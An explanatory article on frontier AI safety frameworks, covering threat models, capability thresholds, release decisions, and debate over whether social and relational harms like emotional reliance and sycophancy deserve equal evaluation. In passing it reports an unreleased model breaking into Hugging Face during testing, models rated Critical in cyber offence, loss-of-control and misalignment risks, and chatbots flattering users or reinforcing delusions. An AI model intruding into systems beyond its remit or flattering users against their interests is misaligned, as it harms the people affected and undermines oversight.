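# Why frontier AI safety frameworks focus on catastrophe, and what equal evaluation of social and relational harms would take

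## How a frontier safety framework works and which harms it covers

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's policy on which severe risks it tests its most capable models for and what it does when a test shows danger. Most frameworks cover a short list of catastrophic risks, meaning risks of deaths, injuries or economic damage above a stated threshold. The list usually includes help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI development or escape human control. Other teams in the same companies handle other harms, such as a user's dependence on a chatbot or discrimination in its answers, and work under less formal rules. People who study AI disagree about whether this division makes sense.

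### Origins

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, according to its own report, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put the first such policy into effect on 19 September of that year. Anthropic (2023) limited its commitments to catastrophic risks, which it defined as large-scale devastation ("thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage") that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

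OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2025). Google DeepMind was third, in May 2024, according to the newsletter frontierrisk (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). That same month, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety, to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more have since joined them. By December 2025, METR counted only twelve companies with a published framework.

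The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but some developers must now have one by law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk.

### From threat model to release decision

The companies' frameworks use different terms but share most of their parts. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), shows how these parts fit together.

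The process starts with a threat model, which describes a causal path from something a model can do to a specific harm. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI considers a novice, someone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject, who may want to make a known pathogen or poison but not know how. A model that supplies the missing expertise, including help with troubleshooting laboratory work, removes part of the obstacle and makes biological or chemical terrorism more likely and more frequent. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reviews and approves the threat model. All later steps depend on it because it defines which user the evaluators should consider and what that user must remain unable to do.

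OpenAI derives a capability threshold from the threat model, which is the level of ability at which the company must add new safeguards. A model is High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI judges this by comparing a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found that year does not qualify as High. A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can complete the whole engineering and synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and it must halt further development of a Critical model until it has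 specified safeguards that would meet the Critical level.

Neither threshold requires that anyone has already been harmed. OpenAI argues that new kinds of severe risk may call for heavy safeguards against events that have never happened.

The evaluation then has to establish whether a given model has crossed the threshold. Domain experts developed OpenAI's biological tests, which follow five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release). Some check whether the model can use outside tools, for example to order precursor materials online. OpenAI runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, rather than the public version. It uses the highest settings and the best available scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools. OpenAI does this to learn what a determined attacker could get the model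 to do, and even then it treats the result as a lower bound.

Every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment, and each test has a preset score that signals the model may have crossed a threshold. If the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, it can order what OpenAI calls a deep dive, such as probing by human experts or a study in a physical laboratory. The final judgement rests on all the evidence together. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet legal requirements, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

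If a model is over the threshold, the company has to build safeguards and show that they work. OpenAI lists several safeguards against a malicious novice: the model can refuse to help and resist attempts to trick it, monitors can catch people who get through, or the company can restrict access to users it trusts. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them may be able to remove the refusals. For each safeguard, OpenAI commits to naming a way to measure how well it works and how effective it must be.

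The test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is probably the loosest part of the procedure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, calls the High standard "super vague" and says it leaves unclear what level of assurance would suffice. OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. It may do so only if overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise, it publicly acknowledges the change, and it stays more protective than the competitor.

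The release decision comes last. The Safety Advisory Group receives one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects its recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A failed evaluation therefore blocks a release only if the executives who run the business agree. They do sometimes hold a model back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT‑6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company withheld because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

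Other companies follow versions of the same procedure. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds called "Critical Capability Levels", along with alert thresholds that warn when a model may reach one before the next full assessment. If a model reaches a critical level, a governance body inside Google must accept a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the company can release the model externally. Anthropic now relies on periodic risk reports, some of which receive outside review. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that version 3 of the company's policy dropped an earlier promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was under control. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting deployment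 in nine, though not the same nine.

### The risks on each company's list

Developers revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. The latest, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses threats under the policy, including misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), the automation of AI research, and novel biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind's current edition is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Rijo (2026) noted in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that it was still the newest in late September.

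In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traces the decision to two events. OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had apparently not published the new framework by December 2026.

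Meanwhile, OpenAI kept using the old levels. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, describes Astra as the company's first model rated Critical in cybersecurity, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports the same rating for another model in November. Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, therefore remains the one to consult, even though it says OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

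The table below shows the company's two frameworks separately because their lists differ. The rows for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind show the position in December 2026. The other nine rows come from METR's survey of December 2025, and some of those companies may have revised their policies since.

| Company | Framework | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, v3.4 | Threats in the August 2026 risk report include misalignment, automated AI research, and novel biological and chemical weapons |
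| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, v2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber offence; CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons); loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, v3.1 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation (exploratory); AI research and misalignment |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy |
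| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological threats; offensive cybersecurity |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Cyber offence; AI research; autonomous replication; biological weapons |
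| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malicious use (malware, child sexual exploitation); harmful outputs (illegal discrimination, insecure code) |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Cyber offence; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |

Almost all the frameworks cover weapons and cyberattacks. Among the largest developers, the main exception to this focus is Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation, which describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and classes it as misuse, so it covers people who use a persuasive model to manipulate others, not users who slowly become attached to an assistant.

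The assessment of manipulation fills about fifteen pages of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), more than the twelve or so on CBRN and the seven on cyber. The report's chapter on safeguards, however, has headings only for cyber and CBRN. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a second, lower tier of thresholds for harm that is "significant but not severe". It has defined these thresholds for CBRN and misalignment but not yet for manipulation, although it leaves room to add more.

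OpenAI lists harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework but sets no tiers for it. The company believes monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than testing before release.

Of the companies on METR's list, only Cohere and NVIDIA name discrimination, and Cohere also names child sexual exploitation. METR notes that both frameworks focus on risks in particular domains and not only on catastrophe. They are also the only two in which METR found neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting deployment, though NVIDIA's includes conditions for halting development. Naming a harm in these frameworks therefore has less effect than it would in OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's, because neither specifies a test result that would require the company to delay a release.

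### Social harm, relational harm and evaluation resource

Social harm is harm to groups, institutions or ordinary life that comes from the widespread use of AI. It includes discrimination, manipulation and loss of privacy. For example, thousands of employers might use the same model to rank job applications, and the model might give slightly lower scores to people whose names suggest a particular ethnic background. No single employer would notice much, and a rejected applicant would have no way to tell, but the harm would add up because the same small bias recurs across a whole labour market.

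Relational harm is a kind of social harm that arises from one person's continuing interaction with an AI system. One example is emotional reliance, the use of an AI system for emotional support to a degree that displaces human relationships or daily functioning. After a divorce, a man might start talking every night to a chatbot that is patient and always available, and after some months stop ringing his friends. Relational harm can also come from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users against the facts or their own interests. If a woman suspects that her neighbours are spying on her and a chatbot agrees each time she brings it up, it can reinforce a delusion over many conversations.

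Neither story involves anyone malicious, and each reply on its own might pass a safety check. That makes both hard to assess with a procedure that tests what a malicious novice could extract from the model.

Evaluation resource means the staff, money, computing power, time, access to data, and authority over release that a company gives to testing for a harm. For the biological threshold, OpenAI has experts to develop the tests, prepares a version of the model that hardly refuses anything, can pay for laboratory studies, and has a standing committee to read the results before launch. Safeguards take further resources. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. Money can't replace authority over release, because a large team with excellent tests has little influence if the launch goes ahead regardless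 of what the team finds.

Companies also test for harms outside their frameworks. This baseline safety testing consists of routine checks before release, such as how a model responds to a user who mentions self-harm. OpenAI writes in the Preparedness Framework that it studies the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being, and works to prevent bias in its products. It handles persuasion outside the framework because it believes the risk does not fit the criteria for inclusion. Google DeepMind likewise leaves risks below the severe level to Google's other safety practices, except those covered by the second tier of thresholds for CBRN and misalignment.

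The disagreement is therefore about how formal and rigorous this other testing is, and whether a bad result can stop a release. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gives some idea of the difference. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi counts 14 pages in the model card, which summarises the everyday safety scores, and 217 in the safety and security report. Google states in the card that its adversarial testing results "satisfied required launch thresholds". So some thresholds exist outside the framework, but outsiders can't tell from that sentence what they are or how close the model came to missing them. On rigour, thezvi complains that Google compared Argon with different older models on different measures so that Argon always came out ahead, and names sycophancy as the clearest case.

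OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including care and human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Those two values are closely related to relational harm. OpenAI said at the same time that its current models, which were already in public use, did not yet fully reflect the new text. By contrast, the Preparedness Framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model that has reached High capability in biology until the company has judged the safeguards sufficient.

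## The case for keeping the frameworks to catastrophic risk

Defenders of the narrow frameworks argue that a procedure able to halt a release should cover only dangers that are very large, new and hard to reverse, and that companies should deal with other harms, such as discrimination or dependence on chatbots, by other means. OpenAI says it works on many risks below its severity bar, and that it set the bar high so that the worst risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) makes the argument most fully. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the paper presents the companies' own case.

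### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability under its Preparedness Framework only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI drew partly on an earlier Meta framework, which the AI policy database AGORA lists as *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* and dates to 3 February 2025. Meta's successor to it, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, has four similar criteria but omits measurability.

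Biological weapons meet all five of OpenAI's criteria fairly easily. Emotional reliance has a mixed record.

A risk is plausible if there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm. With biological weapons, a model gives a novice the expertise to make a known pathogen, and an attack follows. With emotional reliance, someone who has lost touch with his friends may have nobody to notice when he stops looking after himself. Harming thousands of people this way would take a very large number of users. If 100 million people used a chatbot and reliance on it contributed to a grave injury in one user out of 50,000, 2,000 people would be injured. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why emotional reliance arguably meets the plausibility criterion.

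A risk counts as measurable only if tests of a capability closely track the potential for severe harm. Evaluators can ask a model to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure and have experts judge the answer. Emotional reliance would be harder to test because it depends on how a particular person uses the model over months, and the same attentive manner may comfort one user and isolate another. Whether it meets this criterion is therefore arguable too, and depends on whether a test before release can predict what happens over months of use. OpenAI also applies this criterion to risks other than social harms. In 2025 the company moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

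OpenAI's most severe biological case is a new agent that spreads easily and kills a large share of those infected, which it thinks could cause millions of deaths. Emotional reliance meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm only if one adds up the harm to many separate users. The definition allows this, since it doesn't require a single event to affect all the victims, but it doesn't clearly call for it.

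OpenAI counts a risk as net new if the outcome was not possible with the tools of 2021 at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of person. Pathogens and experts who could make them existed in 2021, but a novice could not do the experts' work. People also formed unhealthy attachments to games, celebrities and simpler chatbots, but no product in 2021 could hold a fluent, personal conversation at any hour with millions of people at little cost. Because a new scale or cost is enough, emotional reliance probably meets this criterion.

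User reliance on a model most clearly fails OpenAI's last requirement, that people feel the severe harm immediately or that no feasible remedy exists. A contagious pathogen meets it because nobody can recall the pathogen after its release. Reliance builds over weeks or months, and in that time the developer can retrain the model, change the product or warn the user. A suicide is irreversible for the person and the family, but harm across the population grows slowly enough that a company could notice the early cases and act.

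Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable". It calls these harms serious but leaves them to other safety processes, so a harm can be catastrophic in size and still fall outside Meta's framework because it is slow.

### The expected-loss argument

The Frontier Model Forum argues that sorting risks by severity lets companies allocate resources in proportion to likelihood and impact. It adds that preparing for a catastrophe that will probably never happen can be justified if the catastrophe would be large enough. The reasoning rests on expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

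Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that someone uses an AI model to cause a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that chatbots contribute to 100 deaths every year. The expected loss from the pandemic is ten times larger, even though the pandemic has about a 99% chance of not happening in a given decade (0.999¹⁰), while the chatbot deaths are visible and lead to news stories and lawsuits. A company that set its priorities by counting past victims would spend nothing on preventing a pandemic until one happened.

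Uncertainty about the probability can strengthen the argument. An analyst might be 90% sure that the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000 but think there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The average is still about 1 in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the pessimistic case. A good test of whether models help novices is then very valuable, because the company can use it to find out which case it faces.

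This conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. If the yearly chance of the pandemic is below 1 in 10,000, the 100 steady deaths are the larger expected loss. Nobody knows the true figure. The Forum acknowledges that risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and that numerical estimates often rest on expert opinion rather than historical data. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve companies' frameworks and found that none published probability or severity scores for the risks it had modelled. The companies therefore argue from likelihood and impact without publishing their estimates of either.

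Counting only deaths also favours the pandemic, because a mild harm that reaches enough people can rival a rare disaster. In another invented example, chatbots make a million people 5% worse off for a year, which is equivalent to losing 50,000 healthy years of life. A thousand expected deaths, at 40 years of life lost each, come to 40,000.

Expected loss also can't determine how a company should divide its budget, because that depends on how much good the next dollar does. If another million dollars of biological testing cut the chance of the pandemic by 2%, it would save 20 expected lives a year. If the same million halved the chatbot deaths, it would save 50. The argument is a strong reason to test for biological weapons even though no such attack has happened, but a much weaker reason to test less formally for other harms.

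### Mistakes that a company cannot correct

Expected loss is the same whether a thousand deaths occur over a decade or in a week. Defenders of the frameworks think the speed matters, because a slow harm gives people time to learn from it.

Aviation and other dangerous industries became safer partly by investigating accidents and changing their practices. Stelling and colleagues, who criticise the frameworks on other grounds, agree that this may not work for the worst AI risks. An engineered pandemic or an AI system outside human control could do irreversible damage the first time, before anyone could learn from it and improve the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says such events usually come without adequate warning, so developers may not have time to react. For these risks, testing before release matters far more than monitoring afterwards.

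Emotional reliance is easier to correct than a catastrophe when a company runs the chatbot on its own servers. If the company finds that a new version flatters users too much, it can restore the old one. But it can't take back model weights it has published, so people can go on running a harmful companion indefinitely. It also can't correct a harm it doesn't notice. Dependence develops in private conversations and may look like satisfaction, since a user who relies on a chatbot comes back every day. The harm is reversible in practice only if the company looks for it and is willing to have people use the chatbot less.

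### Few triggers and other remedies

Another argument is that a framework with the power to stop a release needs clear thresholds. If a failed test can delay a product worth billions of dollars, people inside the company will look for reasons to dismiss the result, and an unclear threshold gives them one. Meta says its criteria are meant to produce a framework it can implement and use to make evidence-based decisions.

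OpenAI's Astra model is an example of a clear trigger at work. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra and has since that day monitored all use of the model with tools, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The Critical rating that OpenAI gave Astra in September means that the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Evaluators can check this description fairly directly, whereas it is much harder to say how much loneliness should stop a release.

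The Frontier Model Forum also argues that governments everywhere regard mass-casualty weapons as dangerous, and that international laws and norms already cover some of them, while views of other AI risks may vary with culture. For example, one society may see nightly conversations with a machine as a sign of distress and another as ordinary company for an elderly person who lives alone, so setting a single worldwide threshold would mean choosing between those views.

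Adding tests that can block a release also adds false alarms. If each test wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 14% of safe models will fail at least one of three tests, and about 64% will fail at least one of twenty. Staff who see most launches blocked for no good reason will learn to override the tests, including the ones for biological weapons. This is a good argument against letting each of twenty tests block a release on its own, but a company could still run all twenty with equal care and give only some of them that power.

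When OpenAI narrowed its list in April 2025, several outside experts praised the clearer risk categories and the stronger emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication, while others raised concerns (Fortune, 2025).

Defenders also point out that ordinary harms have other remedies. A rejected job applicant can sue under discrimination law and a regulator can act against a deceptive product, but neither remedy would help much after a pandemic. AI companies also have other ways to address ordinary harms. OpenAI handles political manipulation through usage rules, investigations of misuse, and support for state laws on labelling AI content, because it thinks many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. Meta describes a mandatory, company-wide risk review in which teams must show that they have sufficiently reduced the risks of a new product or feature before launch. It also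 promises to publish tests of whether each frontier model follows a written specification of its intended behaviour, which covers honesty and "reasonable care" among other things.

If Meta's review works as described, harms outside its framework can already delay a product. But the framework gives no thresholds for that review, while it describes in some detail which biological and cyber capabilities would trigger new safeguards. Legal remedies are also limited, because they depend on someone recognising the harm and tracing it to the model, which a rejected applicant or a dependent user may be unable to do.

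### How the law draws the line

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice. The framework covers risks including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident".

The legal definition's threshold of fifty deaths is far lower than the thousands in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the words "single incident" largely keep it from covering many more kinds of harm. Suppose a chatbot contributed to the suicides of 60 users in one year, in different cities and after different conversations. On the natural reading, those are 60 incidents with one death each, so they would not count, and neither would 5,000 such deaths, although a single poisoning that killed 51 people would.

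Harms that reach people one at a time therefore fall outside the definition, however large the total. A law that kept California's number but counted deaths over a year would cover a different set of risks. Even under the present wording, if a faulty update encouraged delusions in thousands of users, a lawyer might argue that its release was a single incident. It would be much harder to argue this about a slow rise in dependence across many versions of a product.

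The Governance Framework's category of harmful manipulation does little to cover such harms. OpenAI describes it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. Both are deliberate campaigns aimed at the public, so a chatbot that makes a lonely user more dependent without anyone intending it fits poorly.

The law sets a minimum that companies can exceed. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. But the penalties may discourage additions. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, and that what counts as a violation is unclear. If a company added a promise about emotional reliance to its framework, it could be fined for breaking it, a risk that competitors without such a promise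 would not face.

### Objection: the severity bar is a choice

Critics reply that the nature of risk does not require a threshold of thousands of deaths. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers share no standard numerical definition of catastrophe, and it uses government practice for comparison. The UK's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. FEMA, the US emergency agency, gives no number and refers to "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption".

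| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Economic damage | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Immediate, or impossible to remedy |
| Meta | Large-scale and devastating; no number | No number | Immediate, or impossible to remedy |
| Frontier Model Forum | Severe harm to many people; no number | Tens of billions of dollars | Possibly instantaneous or irreversible |
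| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds | One event |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | One incident |

The thresholds in the table differ by a factor of at least 40 for deaths and 200 for money. Defenders of the frameworks can fairly answer that any rule needs a line somewhere, and that a speed limit is still useful even though it could have been slightly higher. But lowering the thresholds would do little to bring emotional reliance under the frameworks, because the conditions on timing exclude it, so it is those conditions that need a justification.

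The companies do not apply them strictly. Meta lists large-scale fraud as a catastrophic outcome, including "pig butchering", a scam in which a criminal befriends or courts a victim for weeks before taking their money. That harm reaches people one at a time, develops gradually and works through a relationship. Meta can include it because a criminal causes it, the losses are countable, and evaluators can test for the abilities it requires, such as running tens of thousands of convincing accounts. Emotional reliance usually involves no criminal or countable losses, but Meta's example shows that a company can choose to add up harm across separate victims in its framework.

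Loss of control gets flexible treatment as well. Meta tests for failures of testing and monitoring and assumes that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize", rather than listing the disasters that might follow if people could no longer direct or shut down an AI system. OpenAI similarly tracks AI self-improvement, although faster research does not itself injure anyone. Its High threshold is a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Both decisions make sense because losing control of AI systems could make every other mistake harder to correct. But the companies have accepted a less direct path to harm here than their criteria seem to demand, and they could do the same elsewhere.

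Stelling and colleagues found that most companies give no reasons for the risks they leave out. They praise OpenAI and Meta for publishing criteria but note that neither explains why the excluded categories don't meet those criteria. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025, and thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company's reasoning was "entirely unpersuasive".

### Objection: narrow scope has not produced rigour

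If companies limit their frameworks so that they can be strict about a few dangers, the frameworks ought to be strict. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, checked whether they are by grading twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. Two researchers scored the documents and two others reviewed the results.

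| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
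| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |

Some of the lowest marks are for features that are supposed to justify a narrow scope. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Many companies also write that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, so outsiders can't predict what would follow a failed test. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Almost none had a process for discovering kinds of risk not already on their lists.

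xAI's framework shows how easily a company can drop a clear trigger. The draft set specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, did not. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results.

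The study has several limits. It grades what companies wrote, so a careful company with a vague document scores lower than a careless one with a detailed document. It checks whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good. The standard is deliberately demanding, and industries that met it had decades to do so. Anthropic's grades are for version 2.2 of its policy, which predates the February 2026 rewrite. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

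Defenders can answer that the low scores are a reason to finish the existing work before adding to it. A company that can't yet define an acceptable level of biological risk is unlikely to do better at defining one for loneliness. The scores support this a little. METR found that two companies' frameworks, NVIDIA's and Cohere's, do not focus solely on catastrophe, and they scored 16% and 8%, both below the median. But two companies are too few to show that a wider scope weakens a framework, and Magic and Naver, whose frameworks list only severe risks, scored just as poorly.

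Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Governance includes naming an executive responsible for risk, involving internal auditors and reporting to the board. A company could adopt all of these measures without adding any risks to its list, and they would work just as well for emotional reliance as for biological weapons.

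## The case that harms already occurring are under-evaluated

Critics of the narrow frameworks point to harms that people already suffer. Chatbots have produced replies that encourage eating disorders, and families have sued developers over suicides. The critics argue that companies have at least as much reason to test for a harm that is observed, widespread and traceable to their product choices as for one they only forecast. This argument is compatible with believing that a pandemic would be far worse than anything a chatbot does today. The dispute is over how hard companies should look for a harm, and critics think a record of injured users justifies more effort.

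### From observed harm to a claim on testing

The expected loss from an engineered pandemic depends on a probability that nobody knows. For a harm that has already been observed, the main unknown is how many people it affects, and a company can narrow the range by studying its own users. The number may be large even if the harm is rare. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, so an update that left one user in 10,000 more isolated would affect more than 90,000 people.

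Traceability matters because it shows the company what it can change. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that all large AI systems have social impacts but that these "differ dramatically in scale and distribution across development choices". Developers choose the training data, how warmly a chatbot talks and whether it tries to prolong a conversation. A test that compares two versions of the product can therefore influence these choices before launch.

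A company can also use observed harm to check its tests. Suppose a sycophancy test shows that a new version of a model flatters users less than the old one, but complaints about flattery double after release. The company then knows its test is poor and can improve it. It can't check a test for help with biological weapons this way unless somebody carries out an attack.

Traceability is also the hardest condition to establish. A person who becomes isolated while using a chatbot might have become isolated without it, and developers contest the link. Character.ai, for example, denies a mother's claim that its chatbot manipulated her son into suicide. But OpenAI requires only a plausible causal path for biological weapons, not proof of cause. A company that waits for proof before testing for emotional reliance applies a stricter standard to that harm than to a pandemic.

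### Taxonomies of harm

The argument comes largely from AI ethics, a field that studies how AI systems affect fairness, rights and social institutions. Researchers in this field have drawn up taxonomies, or structured lists, of the harms that AI systems can cause. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, describe a widely cited one by Weidinger and colleagues, who reviewed the literature on language models and held workshops with experts. It covers:

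- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as a model leaking private data it has memorised
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from human-computer interaction
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

Weapons and cyberattacks would fit under malicious uses, so the dangers that dominate the frameworks fall roughly within one area of this list. Relational harm fits best under human-computer interaction.

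Another taxonomy, by Shelby and colleagues, classifies harms partly by who is harmed and what they lose. A representational harm reinforces the subordination of a social group, for example by stereotyping its members. An allocative harm withholds opportunities, resources or information from a marginalised group. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system fails more often for some groups than for others. The taxonomy also includes interpersonal harms, which damage relationships or take away a person's privacy or agency, and harms to society at large.

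Solaiman and colleagues (2023) separate two levels of evaluation. Base-level evaluations examine properties of the model, such as how it associates names with competence. People- and society-level evaluations examine what happens once people use the model, including its effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority. In the hiring example, a developer can measure before release whether the model scores the same application lower under a different name. Finding out whether a labour market has become less fair would require data from employers and applicants.

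Governments, too, initially took a much broader view of safety than the companies' frameworks did. When the UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the government's list of safety-relevant properties included psychological impacts, manipulation, influence on democracy and systemic discrimination. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the philosopher Seth Lazar argued in *Science* that year that making advanced AI safe means protecting human rights, social justice and democracy.

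### Adding psychological but not systemic harms

In a draft paper, Fearnley and colleagues propose a compromise that would widen the definition of harm used in system safety, the engineering discipline that grew up around industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The discipline defines risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and a system counts as safe if its risk is acceptable. For decades "harm" meant physical harm to people, property or, more recently, the environment. Fearnley and colleagues think this worked because older systems followed fixed rules in one domain and could do little other damage. They would add psychological harm because AI systems can do more kinds of damage, but they would leave out systemic harms, which affect whole communities or social structures, such as racial bias in access to healthcare or the erosion of democratic norms.

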